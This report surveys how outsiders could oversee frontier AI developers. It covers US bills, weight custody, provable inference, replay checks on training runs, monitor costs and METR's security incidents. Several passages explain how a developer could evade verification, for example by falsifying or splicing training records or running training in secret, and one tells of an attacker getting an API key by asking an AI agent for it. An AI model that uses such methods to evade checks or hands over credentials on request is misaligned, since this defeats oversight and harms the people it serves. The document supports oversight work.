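Before New York's law took effect, amendments agreed with the governor removed its strongest provision, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law is close to California's but requires serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

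Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, whereas OpenAI decides whether Transluce may see more than the two first agreed. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model even during training.

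According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, that version would also have overridden some state laws. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Sexton found a gap in the July text, which never required anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. There is a similar gap for broken commitments. If Larkfield trained past its limit, its verifier might find a clear breach but no imminent catastrophe, and the emergency power would not apply. Ordinary penalties for broken commitments and false statements would then matter more.

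Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would close Sexton's gap by requiring developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act is closest to the bank examiner model. It would place government evaluators inside companies, hold models to government standards, and let officials require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. A promise like Larkfield's could then become a legal duty. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed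 it in January 2027, evaluators might not arrive until July 2028, although the emergency power would take effect almost immediately.

Anthropic's draft sets a high bar for intervention. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it requires a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

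Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill's strict test for interventions could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The government halted Fable 5 by directive, so the test would also protect developers from arbitrary decisions. But Anthropic would be choosing the test for interventions against itself. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company would rewrite the part overriding state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

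The White House may get outsiders into AI companies before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The deadline is set by the executive branch rather than by statute, and the developers would hire their own auditors.

### Too few examiners

Any of the federal schemes would need a capable public agency, and the most likely candidate is small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models companies submit voluntarily, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton says observers across the political spectrum consider it understaffed, and wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year whether it tests models itself or oversees private verifiers. By comparison, the NRC has spent more than $900 million a year in recent years, most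 of it recovered through industry fees.

Just having examiners on site would not be very expensive. If each examiner costs $300,000 a year including overheads, placing six at each of five companies, to match METR's team at Anthropic, would cost $9 million. But that is three-fifths of CAISI's budget, and it doesn't cover testing any models. ARI's final phase would involve far more work. It lists five areas of risk, so five developers with two verifiers for each area would require 50 examinations in every cycle.

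ARI thinks government can maintain deep expertise but probably can't handle the volume of work, which is its main reason for allowing private verifiers. Licensing verifiers would not create more experts, and agencies, verifiers and AI companies would compete for many of the same people. Fees on developers could let agencies and verifiers offer better pay, but agencies would also need an exemption from ordinary federal pay scales, which ARI proposes.

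Even a well-funded agency would lack some of the methods it needs. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, objects that the blueprint's main requirements, including tests for severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is a serious problem for judging whether a safety framework is adequate, but less of one for checking compliance. For example, an examiner could determine whether Larkfield stopped on day 116 mostly from records and interviews. An agency could therefore start with compliance while researchers work on better tests.

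### When the examiner is late

A law that requires review before release also has to specify whether the developer may proceed if the review isn't finished on time. Under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, a company may generally begin human trials of a new drug 30 days after applying, unless the agency objects. But it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its own target date.

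If AI law followed the rule for trials, an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. If an agency had 60 days to review Larkfield's checkpoint, Larkfield could submit it on day 116, answer questions slowly, and resume training on day 176 without anyone having judged the checkpoint safe. The rule for drug sales would prevent this, but it would let an agency block a model by doing nothing, and developers who remember Fable 5 would worry that the agency might do so for political reasons. Sexton also notes that companies release frontier models every few months, while the FDA can take years to act.

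ARI's plan uses different defaults for different situations. If a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work stops until they resolve the dispute. An emergency order, however, lapses if the court has not ruled within a fixed period. A rule for routine reviews could pause the time limit whenever a developer withheld something the examiners had asked for, so that Larkfield would gain nothing by stalling. This rule would not help with government delays, which could be common with CAISI at its present size.

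## The case for custody of model weights and technical checks on training

Everyone else has to trust what embedded evaluators and government examiners report. These monitors may miss things or grow too friendly with a company's staff, and there may be too few of them. Some researchers would rather rely on assets that an outsider holds and on mathematics that anyone can check. Harack and colleagues think human inspectors could start work sooner than most technical systems, but are too unreliable and too much of a security risk to verify an international agreement on their own.

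Domestic law raises the same worry. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than about 10^25 operations. The Act relies on developers to report their own totals, and nobody has a technical way to check them.

Talk of "custody" can mean any of four designs, which differ mainly in who can use the weights.

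| Design | What the outsider holds | Who can run the model | What the outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | The weights and the software to run them | The developer and the custodian | What the deposited model can do |
| Split key | Part of the key to encrypted weights | Nobody alone | That nobody unlocked the encrypted file without a second party's consent |
| Commitment with proofs of retention | A short fingerprint | The developer | That the developer still has the same file |
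| Jointly trusted data centre | Nothing permanently | The developer, plus the shared facility for agreed tests | That the files behind a commitment pass those tests |

### A full copy with a custodian

Larkfield, the fictional developer that promised to pause at 10^27 operations, could deposit its day-116 checkpoint with a custodian, along with the software needed to run it. The custodian would fingerprint and date the file, then run the model on its own machines to check that the deposit works, as software escrow agents do. It would then store the file and release it only if an agreed event occurred, such as a regulator's order after an accident.

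A custodian can easily store a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

The main benefit is that investigators could still examine the model if Larkfield deleted its own copy or refused to cooperate. But Larkfield could train its own copy further, or deposit a tamer model than the one its staff use. The custodian could compare the deposited model's answers with those of Larkfield's product, but that would not reveal which model Larkfield was running internally.

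### A key that no party holds alone

Alternatively, Larkfield could encrypt the checkpoint and split the key. A common method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised in 1979. If the key were the number 7, Larkfield could draw a sloping line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at 7, and give three parties one point each, say (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them could redraw the line and read off the key. One party alone couldn't work it out, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems apply the same principle with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock.

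If Larkfield, the custodian and a regulator hold the three shares, Larkfield needs one of the others to agree before it can unlock the checkpoint and resume training. The custodian and the regulator could both refuse until the outside laboratory had finished its assessment. The split key is the only one of the four designs that could stop Larkfield from breaking its promise, rather than help expose the breach later. Three shares are also safer than two, because if the custodian lost its share, Larkfield and the regulator could still recover the model, which matters if millions of people depend on it.

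Encrypted weights are vulnerable during use, because chips normally have to decrypt them first. Whoever controls the machine at that moment may be able to save an unencrypted copy, and Larkfield had the unencrypted weights throughout training anyway. Some current chips partly address this with confidential computing, which decrypts data only inside protected memory. The key holders can then withhold the key from any program they haven't approved. But inspectors would still have to establish that no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere.

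### A fingerprint and regular proof that the file still exists

With a cryptographic commitment, the outsider holds only the file's fingerprint, a short string of characters that Larkfield calculates with a public formula and publishes. Finding a different file that gives the same string is practically impossible.

Publishing the string again a year later would not show that Larkfield still had the file, since it could have kept the string and deleted the weights. A proof of retention deals with this:

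1. Larkfield divides the file into blocks and fingerprints each one. It then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree. Larkfield publishes the final fingerprint, the root.
2. Every month, say, an outsider picks some blocks at random.
3. Larkfield produces those blocks, with the few intermediate fingerprints that connect each of them to the root.
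4. The outsider recalculates the root. If it matches, Larkfield still has those blocks unchanged.

A 2-terabyte file contains 2 million blocks of a megabyte each. If Larkfield had lost 1 per cent of them, a request for 300 random blocks would reveal the loss about 95 per cent of the time. More elaborate versions of this check let Larkfield prove it has the blocks without disclosing them, so the outsider does not slowly accumulate the weights.

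Third-party custody of weights could let outsiders check some promises that developers have already made. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders currently cannot confirm that it is doing so.

Proofs of retention show only that the company still has the file it registered. Larkfield could register 2 terabytes of zeros and pass every check by keeping them. To rule that out, an auditor with access to the model would have to examine the file when Larkfield registers it. Even then, the commitment shows only that the file has not changed, and Larkfield could still be using a different model.

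### A data centre that both sides trust

Inspectors may need to test weights that the company won't hand over, using questions that they don't want the company to see. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a "trusted cluster" for this, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Harack and colleagues develop the idea into a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement build, maintain and guard together.

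Larkfield would first publish commitments to its weights, code and training data. For each inspection, it would send the encrypted files to the shared facility, which would check them against the commitments. The inspectors would then load their tests. The facility would run them, release a result in an agreed format and wipe its memory, so neither side would see the other's secrets.

A hostile inspector could write a test that secretly copied out the weights. Larkfield could demand to read the code first, but it would then learn what the test looked for and could train its next model to pass. Harack and colleagues suggest developing methods to show that a private test does what its author claims without revealing its content. Restricting the test's output also helps a great deal, because a thousand pass-or-fail results can carry at most 1,000 bits of information, while a 2-terabyte weight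 file holds 16 trillion.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a design for agreements between rival states, assumes that neither side will trust the other's processors. The design would therefore have several simple devices from different supply chains repeat the security-critical calculations and compare answers, with guards and sensors to deter tampering.

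A company and its auditor could use a less demanding version. At a May 2026 meeting of researchers, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which builds privacy software, described audits in which the developer keeps its model private and the auditor keeps its tests private, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In both versions, the facility can test only the files the developer has committed to, so it would not find a model Larkfield left out.

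### Proving which model answered

None of these designs, on its own, connects a registered file to the model that people are using. Provable inference is meant to do that. Inference means running a finished model to produce an answer, and making it provable means attaching a mathematical proof that a particular set of weights produced that answer.

In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from several universities and companies released a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without disclosing the secret information behind it, so a user can check the proof without seeing the weights.

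Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that Meta has released for download. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The initial commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. After that, a single high-end chip proves about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds. FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds, whereas the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

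Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it, so no company would prove every reply. But if an outsider picked one reply in 1,000 after Larkfield had sent them all, the proofs would add roughly 7 to 9 per cent to the chip time, and Larkfield could not know in advance which replies it would have to prove.

FlashProve would help most with confirming that the model a company serves to customers is the one METR and Apollo tested, a problem both groups face now. It would help less with unannounced internal use, because a proof shows that certain weights produced a certain reply but not what the company's other chips were doing at the time. The system also has three versions (the research paper, a formal specification with machine-checked security proofs, and the software that runs), and Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that they match.

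Confidential computing offers a cheaper but weaker assurance. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the code it is running, and an auditor can compare this with the published fingerprint of code that anyone can read. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a service of this kind and that Anthropic has published a design for one. The main purpose is to keep users' prompts private, but outsiders could use the same certificates as evidence.

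The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its handling of the signing keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that these chips usually offer limited protection against skilled attackers with physical access, which a developer has to its own chips. Current versions also tend to be impractical for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

### Re-running parts of a training run

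Inspectors could check how Larkfield trained its model by repeating small parts of the training run, as Shavit's 2023 paper suggested. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Larkfield would keep a "training transcript" containing its settings, the data in the order it used them, and regular checkpoints. An inspector would choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, start from the earlier one in each pair, train on the recorded data, and see whether the result matched the later one.

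This works because training with the same starting weights, data and settings leads to nearly the same result each time. The results can differ slightly because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the inspector accepts a small discrepancy.

The developer has to commit to the transcript before anyone chooses what to check. Otherwise it could prepare only the parts that will be checked. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, has the scientist record fingerprints of the checkpoints on a public ledger, then picks the segments to check using a random number generated only after that. *OVIG* (2026) applies a similar rule to companies that train models for paying customers. A committee replays randomly chosen intervals, and the company gets paid only if they all pass.

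Suppose Larkfield divides its run into 10,000 segments, each lasting about 17 minutes on the full cluster. In 100 of them, it used data that it had promised to leave out, and it submitted false records to hide this. The inspectors repeat 300 segments chosen at random, which is only 3 per cent of the run. Each segment has a 99 per cent chance of having an accurate record, so the chance that all 300 do is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false record.

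Even 3 per cent comes to 3 × 10^25 operations, enough to keep 3,000 of Larkfield's chips busy for the whole 116 days. If the checks had to take place in a jointly trusted data centre to protect Larkfield's secrets, that data centre would need to be large.

Sampling catches widespread cheating well but often misses rare cheating. If Larkfield falsified only 10 of the 10,000 segments, 300 checks would catch it about 26 per cent of the time, and the inspectors would have to repeat about a quarter of the run to raise that to 95 per cent. If only one segment were false, 300 checks would miss it 97 per cent of the time.

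One false segment may be enough for a serious deception. Larkfield could train a model on forbidden data, then splice its later checkpoints onto the records of an innocent run, so that only the join was false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends running tests that need little compute on every segment, alongside the more compute-intensive repeats. For instance, inspectors could check that the model's performance improves smoothly, as it normally does during training.

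A developer willing to spend enough might also fabricate a convincing transcript. Shavit built on proof of learning, an earlier method meant to help people prove they had trained a particular model, and noted that other researchers had already found ways to fool it. Shavit left a provably secure version for large training runs as an open problem.

Inspectors do not have to catch every violation to deter cheating. *A system overview* applies a standard result from cryptography, which is that a developer who wants to appear honest has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. If cheating were worth $1 billion to Larkfield, a 95 per cent chance of detection would require a penalty of about $1.05 billion, while a 26 per cent chance would require nearly $3.9 billion. A mismatch can also come from a faulty chip or a software bug, so people would still have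 to make some difficult judgments. The draft calls for an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches, because otherwise a cheat could blame a malfunction and an honest developer could be falsely accused.

### What the developer has to store

If each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 2 terabytes, saving the weights after each of 10,000 training segments would take 20,000 terabytes. To resume training exactly from a checkpoint, inspectors also need the optimiser state, the running record that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. A common method keeps two extra numbers per weight. At four bytes each, these add 8 terabytes per checkpoint, for a total of about 100,000 terabytes across all the checkpoints.

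*SciCheck* reduces this by drawing the segments at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) and letting the scientist delete the rest. Developers of large language models may train on most of their data only once, so they would need more frequent draws, perhaps daily. With 86 segments a day, Larkfield would have to hold about 860 terabytes at a time, plus the segments already drawn.

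Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to use a zero-knowledge proof instead of having inspectors rerun training steps, so that a developer would not have to show anyone its data, weights or model design. Before training, the developer would publish commitments to all three. During training, it would publish fingerprints of intermediate results at every step, while devices on the network cables fingerprinted the traffic between machines. An auditor could then challenge any step for which the developer had kept the weights or could recreate them. The developer would rerun that step on its own chips and prove that the result matched both sets of fingerprints.

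Without the network devices, every fingerprint would come from the developer, which could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to repeat their arithmetic exactly. Earlier estimates for proofs of this kind were hundreds of thousands of times the cost of ordinary training.

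These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. It would cover only the simplest kind of large training run, in one data centre, on a model that uses all its weights for every token. It would not cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which METR is looking for misbehaviour at OpenAI.

### Runs that nobody declared

All these checks start from a list the developer supplies. If Larkfield ends its declared run on time but secretly continues from the last checkpoint on rented chips, inspectors could repeat every segment of the declared run and find nothing wrong. The 95 per cent figure is the chance of finding a false record among those the inspectors have, and they have none from the secret run.

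To find undeclared runs, inspectors have to start with the chips. Shavit proposed a register that tracks who owns every advanced AI chip from the factory onwards. Each chip's built-in software would record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips in person. If a fingerprint matched no declared run, the developer would have to explain it.

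A training run that uses a lot of computation has to occupy many chips for a long time, so inspectors would not need to inspect very many of them. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that reached twice a limit of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Catching smaller runs would take far more inspections, 771 a year if the limit were about 10^25 operations.

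Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and some may be impossible to trace. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and so expected some chips would have to be exempt. Researchers at the May 2026 workshop discussed sensors for inferring a chip's activity from its power use, and methods for proving that its memory is empty. Both could help account for chips that a developer says are idle.

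### How ready the tools are

Commitments and encrypted storage use mature technology, and a developer could adopt them now. More ambitious tools will take longer. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expected new security features inside AI chips to take years. They thought separate devices, such as those on network cables, might need only months of focused work, but acknowledged many unanswered questions about cost and deployment.

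Progress since then has been uneven. Participants at the 2026 workshop thought current methods could prove which model is running, and FlashProve confirmed this six months later. They treated evidence about training mainly as a topic for future research. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, writing in June 2026, expected a usable proof of concept for training in about 36 months, or mid-2029. If Congress passed a law like the SAFE AI Act soon, examiners could by then have been inside companies for about a year.

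In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-specialist's survey published on 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026) says that the technical tools are still not ready to deploy. On this account, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. This suggests that in domestic oversight, too, people could do most of the checking at first and hand over particular questions as the tools improve.

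### Whether another copy is worth the risk of theft

The strongest disagreement about custody is over the extra copy of the weights. Anyone who steals a model can copy it without leaving a trace, as Shavit notes, so a single theft may be irreversible. Critics of full deposits think it is reckless to create another target for thieves in order to make a company more accountable.

The risk added by the copy depends mainly on the custodian's security. Suppose thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from Larkfield. A custodian with equally good but independent security would raise the total to almost 2 per cent. If the custodian's risk were 5 per cent, the total would be about 6 per cent, and most of it would come from the custodian. But the custodian's risk could be much lower than Larkfield's, because Larkfield needs its weights on many connected machines while the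 custodian can keep a drive in a vault.

If the custodian stores only an encrypted copy and someone else holds the key, a thief has to steal both the copy and the key. *A system overview* proposes a stricter rule, under which confidential data would not leave the developer's facility even in encrypted form. That rules out a deposit with an outside custodian, though inspectors could still run tests in a sealed environment on the premises. Location also matters, because a government could seize a custodian's drive or a jointly trusted data centre on its territory.

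Outsiders can learn most of what they want to know about Larkfield without an extra copy of its weights. Its commitment and a proof of inference would be enough to show that Larkfield tested the same weights it later used to serve customers. The case for a deposit is strongest when people fear that the company will destroy or withhold the weights, for example after an accident. A proof of retention would reveal that the weights were missing, but only a second copy could replace them.

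## The objection that outside monitors cost too much and expose secrets

Embedded evaluators, like custodians, give thieves another target, because even an evaluator with no copy of the weights has accounts and passwords that a thief could use. Critics also make an older complaint, that monitors charge too much and get in the way of the business. The evidence on cost comes mostly from US criminal settlements, because AI companies have only just begun to admit outsiders.

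### What companies have paid

The most controversial fee went to John Ashcroft. A company agreed to pay the former US Attorney General between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months as its monitor, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors; Congress Remains Skeptical* (2008). Most monitors whose fees are known cost far less. Eight companies disclosed total costs of $200,000 to $38.7 million for GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009), and half of the totals were below $4 million. But the commodities group Glencore paid $142 million for two monitors in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (2025).

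A monitor who bills by the hour earns more by finding more work to do, and the company has little power to object. Eight of the 13 companies that GAO interviewed had concerns about their monitor's costs or work. One, which had settled a securities fraud case, said that 20 to 30 lawyers billed it each day and that the monitor's team even attended a meeting of a community service organisation. A smaller company said its monitor filed no reports for two years, then charged unexpectedly large amounts to catch up.

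GAO also surveyed companies about their contracts with monitors. Of the 13 that replied, seven had contracts with no provision for dismissing the monitor, and three had contracts that forbade it. Some companies didn't know they could complain to prosecutors, and three that did know feared repercussions. Another company complained to a US Attorney about its monitor's proposed fees, was told to resolve the matter itself, and signed the contract anyway.

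Even so, nine of the 13 survey respondents thought their monitor's total pay was reasonable for the work. The complaints are also one-sided, since the monitor with the large team declined to talk to GAO. GAO's evidence shows that companies had trouble controlling costs, but not that monitors were generally overpaid.

Monitors can also extend their work beyond the original offence. The drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb had a monitor because of alleged accounting fraud. According to *Corporate Monitors*, the monitor also investigated an undisclosed agreement with a generic drug maker, which raised antitrust problems, and insisted that the company dismiss its chief executive and general counsel, which it did. Critics thought such power practically put the government on the company's board. But the undisclosed agreement was a real problem, and a monitor with a narrower task might have had to ignore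 it.

Another complaint is that monitors don't understand the business. Galeotti accepts that they may not be "fully attuned" to it, and tells prosecutors not to assume that a company is being obstructive when it disputes a recommendation. At least 23 of the 42 monitors GAO counted had worked for the Justice Department. That experience would be of limited use to a monitor checking whether Larkfield had stopped training.

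### How cost shaped Justice Department policy

Criticism of Ashcroft's fee apparently prompted Morford's 2008 memorandum. After the GAO reported the companies' complaints, the U.S. Department of Justice recommended that its officials meet each monitored company at least once a year and, if necessary, discuss the scope and cost of the monitor's work.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2018), which Brian Benczkowski issued as head of the Criminal Division, gave more weight to cost. In an October 2021 speech quoted by the law firm Lowenstein (2023), Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco withdrew any guidance suggesting that monitors should be the exception. Polite's *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2023) kept most of Benczkowski's test but dropped the word "only" and the comparison with costs and burdens.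 Galeotti restored the emphasis on cost in May 2025.

| Guidance | When to impose a monitor | Minimum wait before the company may hire the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Morford, 2008 | Where the facts justify it, after weighing the benefits against the cost and the effect on operations | One year |
| Benczkowski, 2018 | Only where there is a proven need and a clear benefit relative to the expected costs and burdens | Two years |
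| Monaco, 2021, and Polite, 2023 | No presumption either way; Polite lists ten factors, such as whether senior managers took part in the crime | Three years, under Polite |
| Galeotti, 2025 | Where the benefit outweighs the cost, after four tests | Two years |

Under Galeotti's tests, prosecutors consider whether the crime could recur in a way that significantly harms US interests, whether another regulator can supervise the company well enough, whether its compliance programme already works, and whether it can test and update that programme itself. An AI developer would be a stronger candidate for a monitor than a bank on the second test, because banks already have examiners.

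Galeotti also set tighter controls on spending. The monitor must accept a cap on hourly rates and submit a budget for the whole job, then an updated estimate before each phase. The total cost must be proportionate to the crime and to the company's profits, size and risk. The company, the monitor and the government must meet at least twice a year, partly to keep the monitor from overreaching.

### The monitorships that ended early

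By early April 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice had paused its corporate monitorships while it considered ending some of them. Companies had been pressing for this, according to *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say* (Prentice and Lynch, 2025). Officials met companies and monitors separately, and asked the monitors about their work and budgets. Nicodemus (2025) reports that Glencore's two monitorships had already ended in March, more than a year early. The department's *Fraud Section Year In Review 2025* reports that the monitorship at Austal USA also ended that year. But the department decided to keep the monitors at TD Bank and Balfour Beatty Communities, a military housing company, according to Lynch and Prentice (2025).

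It is hard to tell how much cost influenced these decisions. Nicodemus suggests that Glencore may have been released early because it improved its compliance programme. Glencore and Austal must now report on their own compliance instead. Of the 39 companies with reporting duties to the Fraud Section in 2025, 33 reported on themselves and six had monitors. Self-reporting is much cheaper, but if an AI developer reported on itself, outsiders would again have to rely on the company's word.

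New monitorships have become rare. Bloom counts one from the Fraud Section in 2021, five in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025. Other sources disagree about 2024 and 2025. Bloomberg Law lists the defence company RTX as still waiting for a monitor after a 2024 settlement, and Tonolli, a deputy chief of the section in 2025, says none of that year's settlements imposed one. Bloom's count leaves out monitors that other parts of the department imposed, such as the one at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

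### Costs at an AI company

Fees have been less of an issue in AI because METR and Transluce don't charge the companies for their assessments. Someone still has to pay the evaluators, and METR relies on donors. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, half of what Glencore paid its monitors in two years.

Delay could cost a developer far more than the evaluators' salaries. Suppose the outside laboratory takes four weeks to assess Larkfield's checkpoint, and each of Larkfield's 100,000 chips costs $2 an hour. If all the chips stood idle, the wait would cost about $134 million, compared with $1.8 million a year for six evaluators at $300,000 each. Larkfield could use the chips for other work, so its loss would be smaller, but it might also fall behind rivals that had made no such promise. Researchers have measured a fall in innovation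 at monitored companies in other industries, which would worry AI developers too.

But this cost comes from Larkfield's promise to wait. A monitor who reads records while training continues need not delay anything. Evaluators who already know the model may finish their assessment sooner than a laboratory that first sees it on day 116.

AI companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as the training details that Anthropic withholds. METR (2026) puts model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category of information. The first three would be valuable to a competitor. But Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report internal incidents, so a company that treats every incident as a trade secret leaves its evaluators with much less to publish.

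Bloom warns that people suing a company might also be able to obtain what it tells its monitor, because attorney–client privilege does not cover those communications. To prevent this, companies that admit outsiders voluntarily would need a law like the one that protects banks.

### Outsiders who visit rivals

The evaluators who understand AI best tend to have worked with several competing developers. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In 2026, METR staff also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and three weeks looking for them in OpenAI's, and found new ones in both. METR therefore knows a good deal about how an agent might evade monitoring at two rival companies.

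An evaluator could pass on a secret without meaning to. After seeing how one company solved a problem, they may find it hard not to draw on that solution when a rival asks for advice.

METR published its rules for preventing leaks in February 2026. The rules divide information into six levels, the most restricted of which is open only to the people working on a project. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and avoid naming its developer even when everyone in the conversation knows. Only researchers involved in evaluating the model can use it or read its output. New staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them not to bet on prediction markets about topics they may have inside knowledge of. They are also told not to confirm that METR *lacks* access to something, since a listener could work out by elimination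 what it does have access to.

These rules limit how many people know each secret, but a researcher who evaluated two rivals' models in turn would still know both companies' secrets. The rules also keep some of the best-informed people in the field from telling the public much of what they know. METR's staff may not use non-public information when commenting on AI developers, and should avoid sweeping comparisons between developers except in official statements.

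### METR's two security incidents

METR had its first incident in March, a month after it published those rules. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, through an app that AI had written. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and got METR's API key, the credential that lets software use a company's models, by asking one of the agents for it.

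Over the next three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. The developer had given METR the credits for free, and the key worked only on public models. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use a lot of computation and often produce strange errors. There was also no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving them access. METR turned off nearly all its public services. Around the same time, a bug in its public transcript viewer made it possible to query unpublished data. The database was supposed to contain results only from non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some from sensitive models. METR took the faulty service down when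 it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually found.

The hackers had probed this service too, but METR saw no sign that they had found the bug or obtained non-public data. METR investigated with outside security consultants and believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. I think the misplaced data is more worrying than the stolen key, because it shows that an organisation with elaborate confidentiality rules can still put a developer's secrets in the wrong place.

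### Which safeguards have been tried

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems, and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys. Both incidents involved machines outside the AI companies, so keeping sensitive work on company premises would also reduce the risk. Developers have already tried this. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, and its six staff at Anthropic use company equipment. A sealed review room, like those proposed for agreements between rival states, would be stricter, but evaluators would find it harder to use their own tools and to keep evidence the company might later dispute.

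Temporary accounts would limit the damage from a stolen password. METR has made its own credentials expire sooner since the incidents. AI companies could also close each evaluator's account automatically when an assessment ends. This would be easy in a six-week pilot but less useful when evaluators stay indefinitely.

Narrow mandates are well established. Morford told prosecutors to make a monitor's duties no broader than necessary to prevent a repeat of the offence, and OpenAI limited the scope of each of its pilots. To prevent what lawyers call a "runaway monitor", Bloom recommends a detailed work plan, agreed after discussion with the company. But Morford also warned against defining the task too narrowly. If Larkfield's monitor could look only at the declared training run, it would have no reason to ask about chips rented elsewhere.

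Budgets for monitors' fees are now Justice Department policy, but the Fraud Section imposed at most one monitor in 2025, so it has had little chance to test them on new cases. ARI's plan to pay private verifiers from a common fund is still a proposal.

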